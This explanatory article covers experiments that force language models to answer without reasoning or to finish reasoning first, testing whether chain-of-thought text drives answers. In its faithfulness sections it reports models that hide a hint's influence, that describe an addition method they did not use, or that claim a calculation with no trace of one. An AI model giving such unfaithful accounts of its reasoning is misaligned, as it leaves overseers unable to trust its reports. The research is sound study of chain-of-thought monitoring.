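# Forcing a language model to answer before reasoning or to finish reasoning first: what the contrast shows about chain-of-thought use

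## Written reasoning and the question of whether a model uses it

A chain of thought is the text in which a large language model works through a problem before it gives a final answer. Models answer many questions more accurately when they write one, especially in mathematics and science, and people who oversee AI systems read these texts for signs of how a model reached its output. Both uses raise the question of whether the written steps produce the answer or the model would have given it anyway. Researchers test this by making a model answer without writing any reasoning, or making it finish its reasoning before it can answer, and comparing the results with an ordinary run of the same model.

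### How a model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. At each step the network reads everything so far, meaning the question and the reply up to that point, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the sampling temperature. The software running the model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

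The temperature sets how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens. Suppose the token "69" scores two points above "71" and no other token has a real chance of being drawn. Then "69" is drawn about 88% of the time at $T=1$, 98% at $T=0.5$ and 73% at $T=2$. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. At any higher temperature, two runs on the same question can diverge at an early token and end in different answers. An experimenter who gets two different answers therefore has to check whether chance alone would explain the difference.

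On a multiple-choice question, an experimenter can stop the text just before the answer letter and read off the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D. These show how confident the model is, which the letter alone does not, since a split of 51 to 49 and a split of 99 to 1 can produce the same letter. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to find out how early in its reasoning a model becomes confident of its answer.

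An experimenter can also write the start of the model's reply, called a prefill, and the model has to continue from there. The network processes those tokens the same way as if the model had sampled them, so prefilling is the basic tool for forcing an answer.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why writing can help a network compute, based on the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models. A Transformer is a fixed stack of layers, and each token passes through it once, from bottom to top. A layer can use what lower layers computed at earlier positions in the text. But a result that first appears near the top of the stack can reach the bottom only if the model writes it as a token, which enters at the bottom on the next step. Once the model has written "84", for example, later computation can start from 84. Any sufficiently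 long series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the written text, which acts as working memory.

The argument applies only to tasks that need more serial steps than one pass through the layers can supply, and nobody can tell whether a question is such a task by looking at it. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish the necessity to think out loud from the propensity to do so. For example, a model may write three paragraphs about a sum it could have done in a single pass.

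### Reasoning models and their tags

For some years, people usually got a chain of thought by asking for one, with a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". Reasoning models write one unprompted because their developers trained them to. DeepSeek-AI described one such training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its template instructs the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, and the training procedure reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The score for R1-Zero, the first model in the series, gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to use of the tags. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew much longer.

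That score did not depend on whether the steps were valid or whether they described what the network was computing. Useful steps raised the reward only by leading to better answers. This is a good reason to expect useful steps on hard problems, but not to expect an accurate account on easy ones, where the model receives the reward for using the tags whatever it writes between them.

The tags also give experimenters a clean place to intervene. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can run with or without reasoning. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers trained both modes into one model, using examples without reasoning whose replies contain an empty reasoning block. When a user turns reasoning off, the chat software prefills the same empty block, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) documents, and the model goes straight to its response. Qwen3 was trained on many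 empty blocks. For a model that was not, the same prefill is off-policy text, meaning text the model would not have written itself, and that alone may make its answer worse.

### Two routes from question to answer

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes two routes by which the question can influence the answer. In one, the question shapes the written steps, and the steps shape the answer. In the other, the question influences the answer directly, through computation inside the network that never appears in the text. The direct route remains available however long the reasoning is, because the network still has the question in its context when it writes the answer. Both routes can contribute to the same answer.

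Researchers have traced how language models do simple arithmetic without writing out steps. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reverse-engineered three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers as points on a helix, which they manipulate to add. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports a general-purpose addition module in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and illustrates it with the problem of which month falls six months after August. These are small sums, so they are limited evidence of how much a larger model can do without written steps.

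A fluent derivation looks the same whichever route produced the answer, so a reader can't tell from the text alone whether the model used it. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added two numbers to get 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, but they had seen it use a different method inside the network. They also compared two written derivations. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, they found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, represented internally. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no evidence of one.

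Examining a model's internal computation doesn't fully settle such cases either. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of that computation, so a calculation it failed to find may still have happened. The method also took a few hours of human effort on prompts of only tens of words, and a reasoning model can write thousands. Tests that change the conditions and see how the answer changes are appealing because they take less work.

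An answer that a model has already reached internally can shape the steps it writes, and those steps can then lead back to the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions and found models that switched to the hinted option and wrote reasoning in its favour without mentioning the hint. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, could predict this before the model had written any reasoning. Such reasoning comes before the answer and may even help to produce it, but it is closer to arguing for an answer than to working one out. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, which later work usually cites for forcing early answers, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) use the term post-hoc reasoning for steps that a model writes after its conclusion is already established, and they point out that sampling the steps before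 the answer does not make them its cause.

### Free run, force answer and force think

In an invented example, a model is asked how many bottles a café keeps if it receives 7 crates of 12 bottles and sends 15 bottles back. The table shows what an experimenter might see in each condition.

| Condition | What the experimenter writes in the reply | What the model might write |
|---|---|---|
| Free run | Nothing | Reasoning of any length, or none, and then 69 |
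| Force answer | An empty reasoning block, then "The answer is" | 69, or a wrong number such as 71 |
| Force think | The opening of a reasoning block, with no answer possible until the steps are complete | 7 × 12 = 84, then 84 − 15 = 69, then the answer 69 |

In a free run, the model's own output determines how long it reasons and when it answers. Force answer removes the written steps, so the model can only answer directly. Force think guarantees that there are written steps, but the model can still reach its answer without using them, so a correct answer after forced reasoning may not depend on that reasoning at all. The two labels are descriptive, and published work uses the terms forced answering or early answering (both in Boppana and colleagues), forced answer completion, empty-think prefill (in Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*) and,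 for reasoning that an experimenter prolongs, budget forcing (in *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026)).

Asking a model to skip its reasoning is a weaker measure because models often reason anyway, a tendency that gives *Thinking Inertia* (2026) its title. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference on a single question, which amounts to asking what number to multiply 10 by to divide it by 2/3. When told to give only the final answer, without any working, a Qwen3 model wrote 84 tokens, including working, and correctly answered 3/2. With the same instruction and the opening of the answer already in place, it wrote 12 tokens and wrongly answered 10 × 3/2. When prompted to reason step by step, it wrote 218 tokens and was right again.

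The wrong answer contains the correct multiplier, so the model seems to have got the arithmetic right but misunderstood what the question asked for. A forced answer can fail for reasons other than a missing calculation.

Ariel and colleagues report that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off. Users who want a direct answer from these models have to ask for one or write the beginning of it themselves.

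### Four different claims

"The model uses its chain of thought" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another.

1. The steps improve accuracy: over a set of questions, the model gets more right with them than without.
2. The steps are necessary: on a given question, the model would not reach the same answer without them.
3. The steps are used on this occasion: in this particular run the answer came from the text, so different text would have led to a different answer.
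4. The steps are a faithful account: they accurately represent the process that produced the answer.

The effect of reasoning on accuracy doesn't show whether a model needed the written steps to reach a given answer. Lanham and colleagues' model scored 28% without reasoning and 43% with it on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but it did not need the steps for any problem it solved both ways. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, reasoning raised the same model's score by only about one point. The model still needed the steps for some of its answers, since cutting the reasoning short affected them more than on any other of the eight tasks except AQuA. The steps probably turned some wrong answers into right ones and about as many right ones into wrong ones. On HellaSwag, a text-completion task, reasoning lowered the score from 71% to 66%.

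A model can use written steps that it doesn't need. In the bottles example, it might give 69 when forced to answer immediately, but in a free run still write "84 − 15" and take its answer from that line. If someone changed the 84 to 94, the model would then answer 79. A forced answer cannot detect this use, because it only shows what the model can do without the steps.

Written reasoning can faithfully describe how a model reached an answer even if the model did not use that text to produce the answer. Anthropic asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found that the network first represented the fact that Dallas is in Texas and then connected this to Austin being the state's capital. Swapping the internal representation of Texas for that of California changed the answer to Sacramento. If Claude had written out those two steps after answering, the text would have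 described its computation correctly but played no part in it.

Researchers disagree about the reverse case, in which a model uses steps that misrepresent how it reached its answer. For example, a hint in the question may steer the reasoning to the hinted answer without the text ever mentioning the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that such steps carry part of the hint's effect on the answer. They argue that the omission makes the account incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any short narrative has to leave out much of what a network computes. Jia and colleagues also accept that steps can be necessary and still omit something that mattered, but they hold that a faithful chain of thought must capture everything in the prompt that bears on the answer. They give formal definitions of these properties, as does *Causal Sufficiency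 and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) for individual steps. The stricter standard seems right for someone who reads the reasoning to catch a hidden influence, because that reader needs to see the hint.

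## How a model is forced to answer at once

To force an immediate answer, an experimenter closes the reasoning block before the model writes anything in it, writes the opening of the answer, and limits how many tokens the model can add. Many published studies leave out one or more of these steps, and the model then often reasons in its reply.

### Building a forced answer

Along with the question, the experimenter gives the model a format for its answer, because the experimenter will have to write the beginning of that answer. Boppana and colleagues asked for the letter of the correct option in JSON, a standard format for structured data, under the label "answer". Ariel and colleagues asked for the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around a result.

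Next comes the reasoning block. *When2Think* (2026), which trains models to decide for themselves whether to reason, gives this layout for a reply without reasoning:

$$\text{question} + \text{opening tag} + \text{closing tag} + \text{answer}$$

In an empty-think prefill, the experimenter begins the model's reply with an opening and a closing thinking tag and nothing between them. The tags differ between model families, so the experimenter has to copy them from the model's own template.

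After an empty block the model can still write anything, including a full worked solution, so the experimenter also writes the start of the answer. On DeepSeek-R1, Boppana and colleagues used the end-of-thinking tag followed by this fragment:

`{ "answer": "`

The fragment ends with a quotation mark, where the requested format calls for a letter. The researchers chose this wording because it gave the highest rate of immediate one-letter answers. They used it to interrupt reasoning at various points, but inserting it before any reasoning produces an immediate answer.

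The limit on further tokens keeps the model from adding steps once it has begun the answer. Boppana and colleagues allowed one token. Ariel and colleagues, whose questions mostly had free-form answers, allowed 16, enough for the longest correct answer in their competition mathematics set with every model's tokenizer. For two other sets of questions, they also stopped the model at the first closing brace. They couldn't do that for competition mathematics because typeset fractions contain braces, so the stop would have cut the fraction off partway.

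For a multiple-choice question, the experimenter can then read the probabilities of the answer letters. Boppana and colleagues took the scores of the four letters, if they were among the 20 most likely next tokens, and applied the softmax to those scores alone. This rescaling can hide a failed intervention. Suppose a model gives A 30%, B 10%, C and D 5% each, and the remaining half to words that would begin a sentence. After rescaling, A has 60%, which doesn't show that the model was as likely to start explaining as to pick a letter. The unscaled total for the letters is therefore worth recording too.

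For a free-form answer, the experimenter lets the model write up to the limit. Ariel and colleagues mostly used greedy decoding. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) instead sampled at temperature 1, after an "Answer:" prefill and a few example questions with answers.

A model forced to answer at once can still use more than one pass through its layers, because every token of the prefill also goes through the network and gives it another position at which to compute. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* tests whether a model can reason during such extra passes by placing filler tokens before "Answer:" and comparing the result with that of the same prompt without filler. A forced answer therefore shows what the model can do without writing steps, which may be more than it can do in one pass.

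### Why asking is not forcing

Most researchers have asked the model to give only its answer. Ariel and colleagues reviewed 20 published comparisons between chain of thought and a direct answer, and in 16 of them nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning anyway. They then measured how much difference this makes.

Their main panel held 29 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download, with up to 35 billion parameters each. With any built-in reasoning mode off, each model answered every question in three conditions:

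- with chain of thought, after the prompt "Let's think step by step";
- with a requested answer, after an instruction to give only the final answer, without any working;
- with a forced answer, after the same instruction but with the opening of the box already in the reply and at most 16 tokens to follow.

The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language tasks). Since small changes in a prompt can shift a model's accuracy, Ariel and colleagues ran each condition with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates and averaged the results.

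They called a requested answer long if it ran past 16 tokens, the limit for forced answers, and defined $w$ as the share of a model's requested answers that were long. The average $w$ was 43% on each of the two mathematics sets and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, $w$ ranged from 0% to 100% across models.

Long replies don't always contain reasoning, so a language model checked a sample of 2,525 replies for steps towards the answer. It found at least one step in 63% of the long replies on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long replies only added text, such as a restatement of the question. At most 1% of short replies contained a step. This makes $w$ a fairly loose upper bound on how often a model reasons.

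The extra text raised accuracy. On the MATH-500 questions that drew long requested answers, those answers were right 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, the models got 17.7% right when forced to answer at once and 46.9% right when they wrote a chain of thought first. The long requested answers therefore gained about 70% of the benefit of reasoning, although the instruction forbade reasoning. In the median model, the share was 47%. Short requested answers scored about the same as forced ones, 24.3% against 27.9%.

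Those figures don't rule out some other difference in the models that reasoned or the questions they reasoned about, so Ariel and colleagues reworded the request and kept the rest of the prompt the same. Models reasoned more often under some wordings than others. In all 13 models whose $w$ on GSM8K changed substantially, requested accuracy rose with $w$, while forced accuracy stayed flat. Without any instruction about working, every requested answer on GSM8K was long. When the request ended "Do not show any working under any circumstances", a third were still long. Forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under every wording.

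The most striking case is Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, run with its reasoning mode off. When asked for the answer alone, it gave long answers to 79% of MATH-500 questions, and every one of those that the judge read contained a reasoning step. Chain of thought raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over these requested answers and by 16.0 points over its forced ones. The forced answers show that the model gets a good deal of its accuracy on competition mathematics from written steps, though a researcher who had only the requested answers would conclude that it hardly needs them.

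Because models differ so much in $w$, the choice of baseline also changes which models seem to benefit most from reasoning. Ariel and colleagues compared every pair of models to see which gained more from chain of thought. Switching from requested to forced answers reversed the order of about one pair in five (21% on MATH-500, 20% on GSM8K, 18% on BIG-Bench Hard). Some of these pairs were near-ties, but on MATH-500, 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains were more than 5 points apart under both baselines also reversed. By comparison, two random templates with the same baseline agreed on the order of 92–96% of pairs. The common claim that larger models gain more from reasoning also depended on the baseline. On MATH-500, it held in seven of eight model series with requested answers but in only four with forced ones.

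#### Correcting for the share of long answers

A researcher who knows $w$ can estimate one gain from the other. Let $F$, $R$ and $C$ be a model's accuracy with forced answers, requested answers and chain of thought. If short requested answers score like forced ones and long requested answers score like chain-of-thought ones, then

$$R = (1-w)F + wC$$

and subtracting both sides from $C$ gives

$$C - R = (1-w)(C - F)$$

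When the baseline is a requested answer, the measured gain is therefore only a fraction $1-w$ of the model's true gain. For Qwen4-Max this predicts $0.21 \times 16.0 = 3.4$ points, close to the 2.7 that Ariel and colleagues measured. Across the panel on MATH-500, forced-answer gains ranked 84 of 406 pairs of models differently from requested-answer gains, and correcting for $w$ reduced this to 24. On GSM8K the correction reduced the number from 83 to 48. On BIG-Bench Hard it helped only when the scoring also accepted right answers in the wrong format.

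The formula is rough for two reasons. First, long requested answers on MATH-500 were less accurate than chain-of-thought answers (38.0% versus 46.9%). Second, the formula treats long and short answers as if they came from equally hard questions, but models reasoned more on hard ones. Each 10-point rise in difficulty multiplied the odds of a long answer by 1.11.

The correction failed on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, which Ariel and colleagues had held back until their other analyses were complete. The two baselines disagreed on 84 pairs before the correction and 88 after it. Many HotpotQA answers are long names, so they raised the limit for forced answers to 64 tokens. Replies of more than 16 tokens were usually just long answers, and only 20% of them contained a reasoning step. Chain of thought also added only 0.7 points over forced answers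 in the median model, so small differences were enough to reorder models. Counting tokens can replace reading the replies only where correct answers are short.

### Reasoning outside the block

Turning off a model's reasoning mode is no more reliable than asking it to answer directly. *Thinking Inertia* tested six models on yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions, with the reasoning mode off or, for one model, at its minimum. A judge model checked the text before each answer for at least one step of inference, and five human annotators agreed with its verdicts 98.8% of the time on average. The researchers then added the instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." For four of the models, they also ran a version that started the reply with "The answer is" and an open box.

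| Type of question | Replies with visible steps, reasoning off | Replies with visible steps, strict instruction added | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, answer already begun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5% | 0.1% | 84% | 75% |
| Multiple choice | 46% | 5% | 78% | 60% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.7% | 62% | 84% | 33% |

The columns on visible steps cover all six models, but the accuracy columns cover only the four that received the prefill. On open-ended mathematics, turning reasoning off had almost no effect on whether the models reasoned. They wrote their steps in the ordinary part of the reply instead. When the prefill prevented them from writing steps before the answer, accuracy fell by 51 points.

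That drop is only a rough measure of what the reasoning steps contributed, because the prefill runs used smaller samples for two models and a different version of a third, and some of the lost points come from malformed answers. Still, for each of the four models, the drop was smallest on yes-or-no questions and largest on open-ended ones, as one would expect if open-ended questions need more written work.

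These prefill runs also show why the token limit matters. They allowed up to 8,192 tokens after the opening of the box, and only 69% of the 22,748 replies contained just an answer. In one of the others, a model asked whether a crab could stretch out fully on a king-sized mattress answered yes, compared the sizes, and then corrected its answer to no. In 6% of replies, a later boxed answer differed from the first. The researchers scored only the answer in the opening box, which excludes such corrections. But a model can also calculate inside that box, as one did when it wrote "170 + 23 - 20 - 13 = 160" there. A 16-token limit would still leave room for a shorter sum, so it's also worth reading a sample of the forced answers.

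A model can also keep reasoning after software inserts the end-of-thinking tag partway through, as some methods do to save tokens. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that models sometimes did this and later wrote a closing tag of their own. With two of these methods, it happened in 23% and 34% of replies from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, 16% and 28% from a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and under 3% from Qwen3-14B. Training probably matters, since the two 14-billion-parameter models differed so much. Qwen3's training on empty reasoning blocks may be part of the reason, though the study didn't test that.

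The text before the second tag looked like a continuation of the interrupted reasoning. It contained the word "Wait", a common sign that a model is rechecking its work, while the text after the tag almost never did. It also tended to be longer when the interruption had cut off more reasoning. In the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the behaviour never appeared on competition mathematics when the model had closed the block itself, but it appeared in about 40% of cases where the inserted tag had cut off at least 90% of the reasoning. Koh and colleagues cite earlier reports of models that also resumed reasoning when forced to answer at the very start, which cuts off all of it.

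They suspected that the network gave the inserted tag too little weight, so they increased later tokens' attention to it. On 99 competition problems where the model had resumed reasoning, this cut the rate of resumption to 19% and halved the typical length of the text that followed. Accuracy on those problems fell from 91.9% to 79.8%, while on the other 401 it rose slightly. The resumed reasoning probably helped the model answer correctly, so a study that counted these replies as answers without further reasoning would have overestimated how well the model does without it.

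The best-known result about answering without a reasoning block has the same limitation. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) filled the block of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." and closed it, a method they called NoThinking. On two sets of theorem-proving problems, NoThinking matched ordinary reasoning with less than a third of the tokens. On a set of competition mathematics problems, with a budget of about 700 tokens, it scored 51.3%, while ordinary reasoning scored 28.9%.

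The model still wrote a step-by-step solution after the block. NoThinking replies were between a fifth and a half of the usual length, except on one coding benchmark, where they were hardly shorter. The method removes the long search that comes before the solution, with its false starts and rechecking. The results are good evidence that this search is often unnecessary, but they provide little evidence about whether the model could do without written steps altogether.

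In the 700-token comparison, Ma and colleagues closed the reasoning block when ordinary reasoning reached the limit and made the model give a final answer. The 28.9% for ordinary reasoning therefore probably includes many answers from a model that had not finished, whereas NoThinking used the same budget for the solution itself. With around 3,500 tokens and a single attempt for each method, ordinary reasoning was ahead again.

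### Checks on a forced answer

Even when the setup leaves no room for reasoning, a wrong forced answer may be due more to the format than to the limits of what the model can work out.

A forced answer has to be readable to be scored. In the prefill runs of *Thinking Inertia*, 33% of replies from DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an opening box that was empty, unclosed or otherwise unusable, and the researchers counted these as wrong. In one case the model closed the box without filling it and then wrote "no, because Hawaii is a U.S. state, not a territory". The model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions was 56% overall and about 77% among usable answers. Ariel and colleagues had the same problem with a later DeepSeek model, whose forced accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard was 19.8% under strict scoring and 65.8% when they also accepted right answers in the wrong form. Human raters confirmed 98% of a sample of answers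 that only the lenient scoring had accepted. On multiple-choice questions, an experimenter can avoid most unreadable answers by letting the model choose only among the listed options. The share of unreadable answers still belongs in the results as a separate figure, since it measures how often the intervention failed.

The answer format affects how often a model shows its steps and how accurate it is, even when the underlying question stays the same. *Thinking Inertia* rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers either as yes-or-no questions about a proposed answer or as open questions. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B showed visible steps in 87% of replies to the original questions, 37% to the yes-or-no version and 90% to the open one. Its accuracy was 78%, 79% and 53% respectively. Checking a proposed number is easier than producing one, and a guess at a yes-or-no question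 is right half the time. A correct forced answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't show that the model could have produced the answer without the options.

Forcing a model to answer at once requires putting the opening of the answer, such as "The answer is", in the model's own reply. *Thinking Inertia* tested Qwen3-32B with that phrase at the end of the user's message instead. The model still wrote out its working every time and scored 72% on a set of competition problems, the same as without the phrase. When its own reply began with the opening, it answered 88% of open-ended mathematics questions without working and got 34% right.

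A prefill can also change the answer in ways unrelated to reasoning. One check is to compare forced answers with requested answers that happened to be short, since neither contains steps. In the median model of Ariel and colleagues' panel, the two differed by 0.1 points on MATH-500 and 3.4 on GSM8K, so beginning the reply for the model did little harm. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was one exception. It hardly ever wrote working when asked not to, yet it scored 36.2% on MATH-500 when asked for the answer and 50.7% when its reply was already begun. It is unclear why opening a box for the answer should help so much. For such a model, the difference between forced and reasoned answers includes an effect of the prefill as well as the effect of reasoning. Ariel and colleagues varied the wording of the request but always used the same opening, so their forced results, though steady, don't show whether other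 openings would give the same scores. Trying several openings would test this.

Many commercial models can't be forced to answer at once, because this requires an interface that lets the user write the start of the reply. *Thinking Inertia* excludes GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash from its prefill runs because no such interface could be confirmed for them. Ariel and colleagues could test Qwen4-Max because Alibaba provides one. They also checked that the provider had billed no reasoning tokens, a useful precaution when the user can't see the reasoning.

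Some flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning off, so a short visible answer may follow a long hidden chain of thought. This doesn't show up in $w$, which counts only the visible reply. Researchers can still ask such a model for a direct answer and report the exact request, the reply lengths and any count of hidden reasoning tokens. If that count is above zero, the reply is not evidence of what the model can do without reasoning.

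## How a model is made to finish reasoning first

Researchers use three procedures to make a model's answer come after reasoning. They open a reasoning block that the model might have skipped, keep the model reasoning past the point where it would have stopped, or paste in a finished chain of thought and ask only for the answer. Each procedure tests something different, though papers describe all three as forcing a model to think.

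| Procedure | What stays the same | What changes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a reasoning block | The question and the model | Whether the model reasons before it answers | Whether reasoning alters a quick answer |
| Prolonging the reasoning (budget forcing) | The question and the reasoning up to the model's natural stop | An inserted word and the reasoning that follows it | Whether more reasoning alters a finished answer |
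| Replaying a chain of thought | The whole reasoning text | The draw of the answer and, in some versions, the question | How firmly the text determines the answer |

A result from one procedure doesn't show what another would find. In the bottles example, a model that has reached 69 by reasoning may still answer 69 after another page of checking. The extra page would then have made no difference to the answer, but the model may still have needed the original steps to reach it.

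### Opening a reasoning block

DeepSeek warns in its usage notes that its R1 reasoning models leave the reasoning block empty for certain queries, which can make the answers worse. It recommends starting every reply with the block's opening tag and a line break. The model then writes the rest itself, first its reasoning, then the closing tag and the answer.

The opening has to suit the model. In *Mid-Think*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried five openings on Qwen3-8B, which usually begins its reasoning with "Okay". On AIME problems, the model scored 21.3% after an empty reasoning block and 71.6% after an opening tag and "Okay". It scored 72.7% with "Okay" and no tag, so the word alone was enough to start full reasoning. Adding "Okay" after an empty block raised the score to 55.3%. The habit seems to come from training examples. In a model whose examples begin with "We need", the later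 text attended most to "We" instead. An experimenter can find the right opening by reading a few runs in which the opening isn't forced.

The model can still close the reasoning block at once or fill it with a restatement of the question. To prevent an early close, the experimenter can suppress the closing tag until the model has written a minimum number of tokens. But if the model would have stopped sooner, this also prolongs its reasoning, so the comparison mixes making the model reason first with making it reason longer. Someone also has to check that the block contains at least one step of inference.

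Asking a model to reason is less reliable than opening a reasoning block for it. *Thinking Inertia* switched off the reasoning modes of six models and then asked them to work step by step. Visible reasoning returned least often on yes-or-no questions and most often on open-ended ones. Models are most likely to answer yes-or-no questions immediately, so asking works least well on the questions where comparing quick and reasoned answers matters most.

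If a model reasons about every question, its ordinary runs can serve as the force-think condition. *Entertain, then Cancel* did this with several models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, comparing their ordinary runs with runs in which it forced the reasoning block to be empty.

### Prolonging the reasoning

In January 2025, Willison (2025), in *r1.py script to run R1 with a min-thinking-tokens parameter*, described a script by Theia Vogel that intercepted R1's closing tag and put "Wait, but", "So" or "Hmm" in its place. The model carried on reasoning as if it had never tried to stop. Later that month Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, published the same idea as budget forcing, along with a model that they had trained on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. The procedure has four steps:

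1. The model reasons until it is about to write the closing tag.
2. The software blocks the tag and, usually, adds "Wait".
3. The model continues from there, and the software repeats the second step as often as the experimenter chooses.
4. The software lets the model close the block and answer.

In the paper's example, the model has to count the r's in "raspberry". It first counts two, but after "Wait" it rereads the word and corrects the count to three.

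Blocking the tag twice and adding "Wait" raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 50.0% to 53.3%, which is one more correct answer out of 30. Adding "Hmm" or "Alternatively" instead, or adding no word, did not change the score. Blocking the tag too many times sent the model into repetitive loops.

Later results with budget forcing were mixed. In *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul tried it on several model families and found that it helped only in some cases. In *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), it made little difference to a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and could lower the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter one. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) restarted a 1.5-billion-parameter model up to 20 times per question. The model's average reasoning grew from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens, while its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell steadily.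 Budget forcing is therefore an unreliable way to improve answers, though it can still be used to test whether an answer is stable.

That test requires an answer from before the extension and one from after it. *Budget Internalization* (2026) took a model's finished reply, discarded the final answer, removed the closing tag, added "Wait" and had the model continue the same reasoning. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) added "Wait" up to three times and collected a new final answer after each addition. Because both answers rest on the same original reasoning, any difference between them must have arisen after the model's natural stop, whereas two separate runs could have diverged at any point.

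"Budget forcing" also refers to the opposite intervention, in which the software closes the block once the reasoning reaches a token limit. *Budget Internalization* uses the term this way, so readers have to check which intervention a study used.

### Replaying a chain of thought

To replay a chain of thought, the experimenter saves the reasoning from an earlier run, places it inside the reasoning block of a new reply and closes the block. They then force an answer, and either sample it many times or read the probability of each option. Sarfati and colleagues read the probabilities at the same answer position after an empty block and after the model's own reasoning, so that only the contents of the block differed.

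A formula shows what replaying isolates. Let $q$ be the question, $r$ a chain of thought and $a$ an answer. When a model reasons before answering, the probability of an answer is

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, r)$$

In an ordinary run, given a question $q$, the model samples a chain of thought $r$ from $P(r \mid q)$ and then an answer $a$ from $P(a \mid q, r)$. A replay keeps $r$ fixed and resamples only the answer.

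Suppose a model answers "69" in 70 of 100 ordinary runs and "71" in the other 30. If each saved reasoning text leads to the same answer every time it is replayed, all the variation came from the reasoning. If each text instead leads to "69" about 70% of the time, the choice of text had no influence on the answer.

The first outcome is common because most chains of thought end by stating their answer, which a model can copy. In those cases, replaying the full text shows that the last line was enough to determine the answer, but not that the earlier steps mattered. Removing every statement of the answer makes a better test, though the model may then work out the last step itself.

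Replaying the text under the original question also lets the model answer directly from the question, without using the text. To find out which it relies on, the experimenter can change the question and keep the text. If the café now receives 8 crates instead of 7, the right answer is 81. A model that still answers 69 has followed the old reasoning, while one that answers 81 has used the new question.

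Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, ran a version of this test with hints. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion, and picked 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved each chain, one sentence at a time, into a prompt with the same question but no hint, and sampled 100 continuations from each point. The hinted answer became more common, usually gradually, as they added more of the text. Because the hint was gone, the text must have carried its influence. The model could continue reasoning after each cut, so this is a less pure replay than one that allows only an answer. It is also a harder test of the text's influence, since the model could correct the text before answering.

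### How inserted text changes the reasoning

Adding "Wait" makes the reasoning longer, but it also suggests that something may be wrong. In *Test-time Prompt Intervention*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) sorted reasoning steps into six kinds and found that certain words tend to accompany each. "Next" goes with a step forward, "Alternatively" with a new approach, and "Wait" with a check of earlier work. They describe budget forcing as a fixed pattern that adds checking and exploration. A changed answer after "Wait" may therefore reflect the prompt to doubt rather than the additional computation.

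One word can also affect much of the text that follows. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) found that, in a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, inserting a single "wait" made further ones about 100 times as likely. Wang, Feng and colleagues, in *Wait, We Don’t Need to “Wait”! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, blocked words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" and shortened the reasoning by 27% to 51% without compromising performance. So much of the text that "Wait" prompts is probably unnecessary rechecking.

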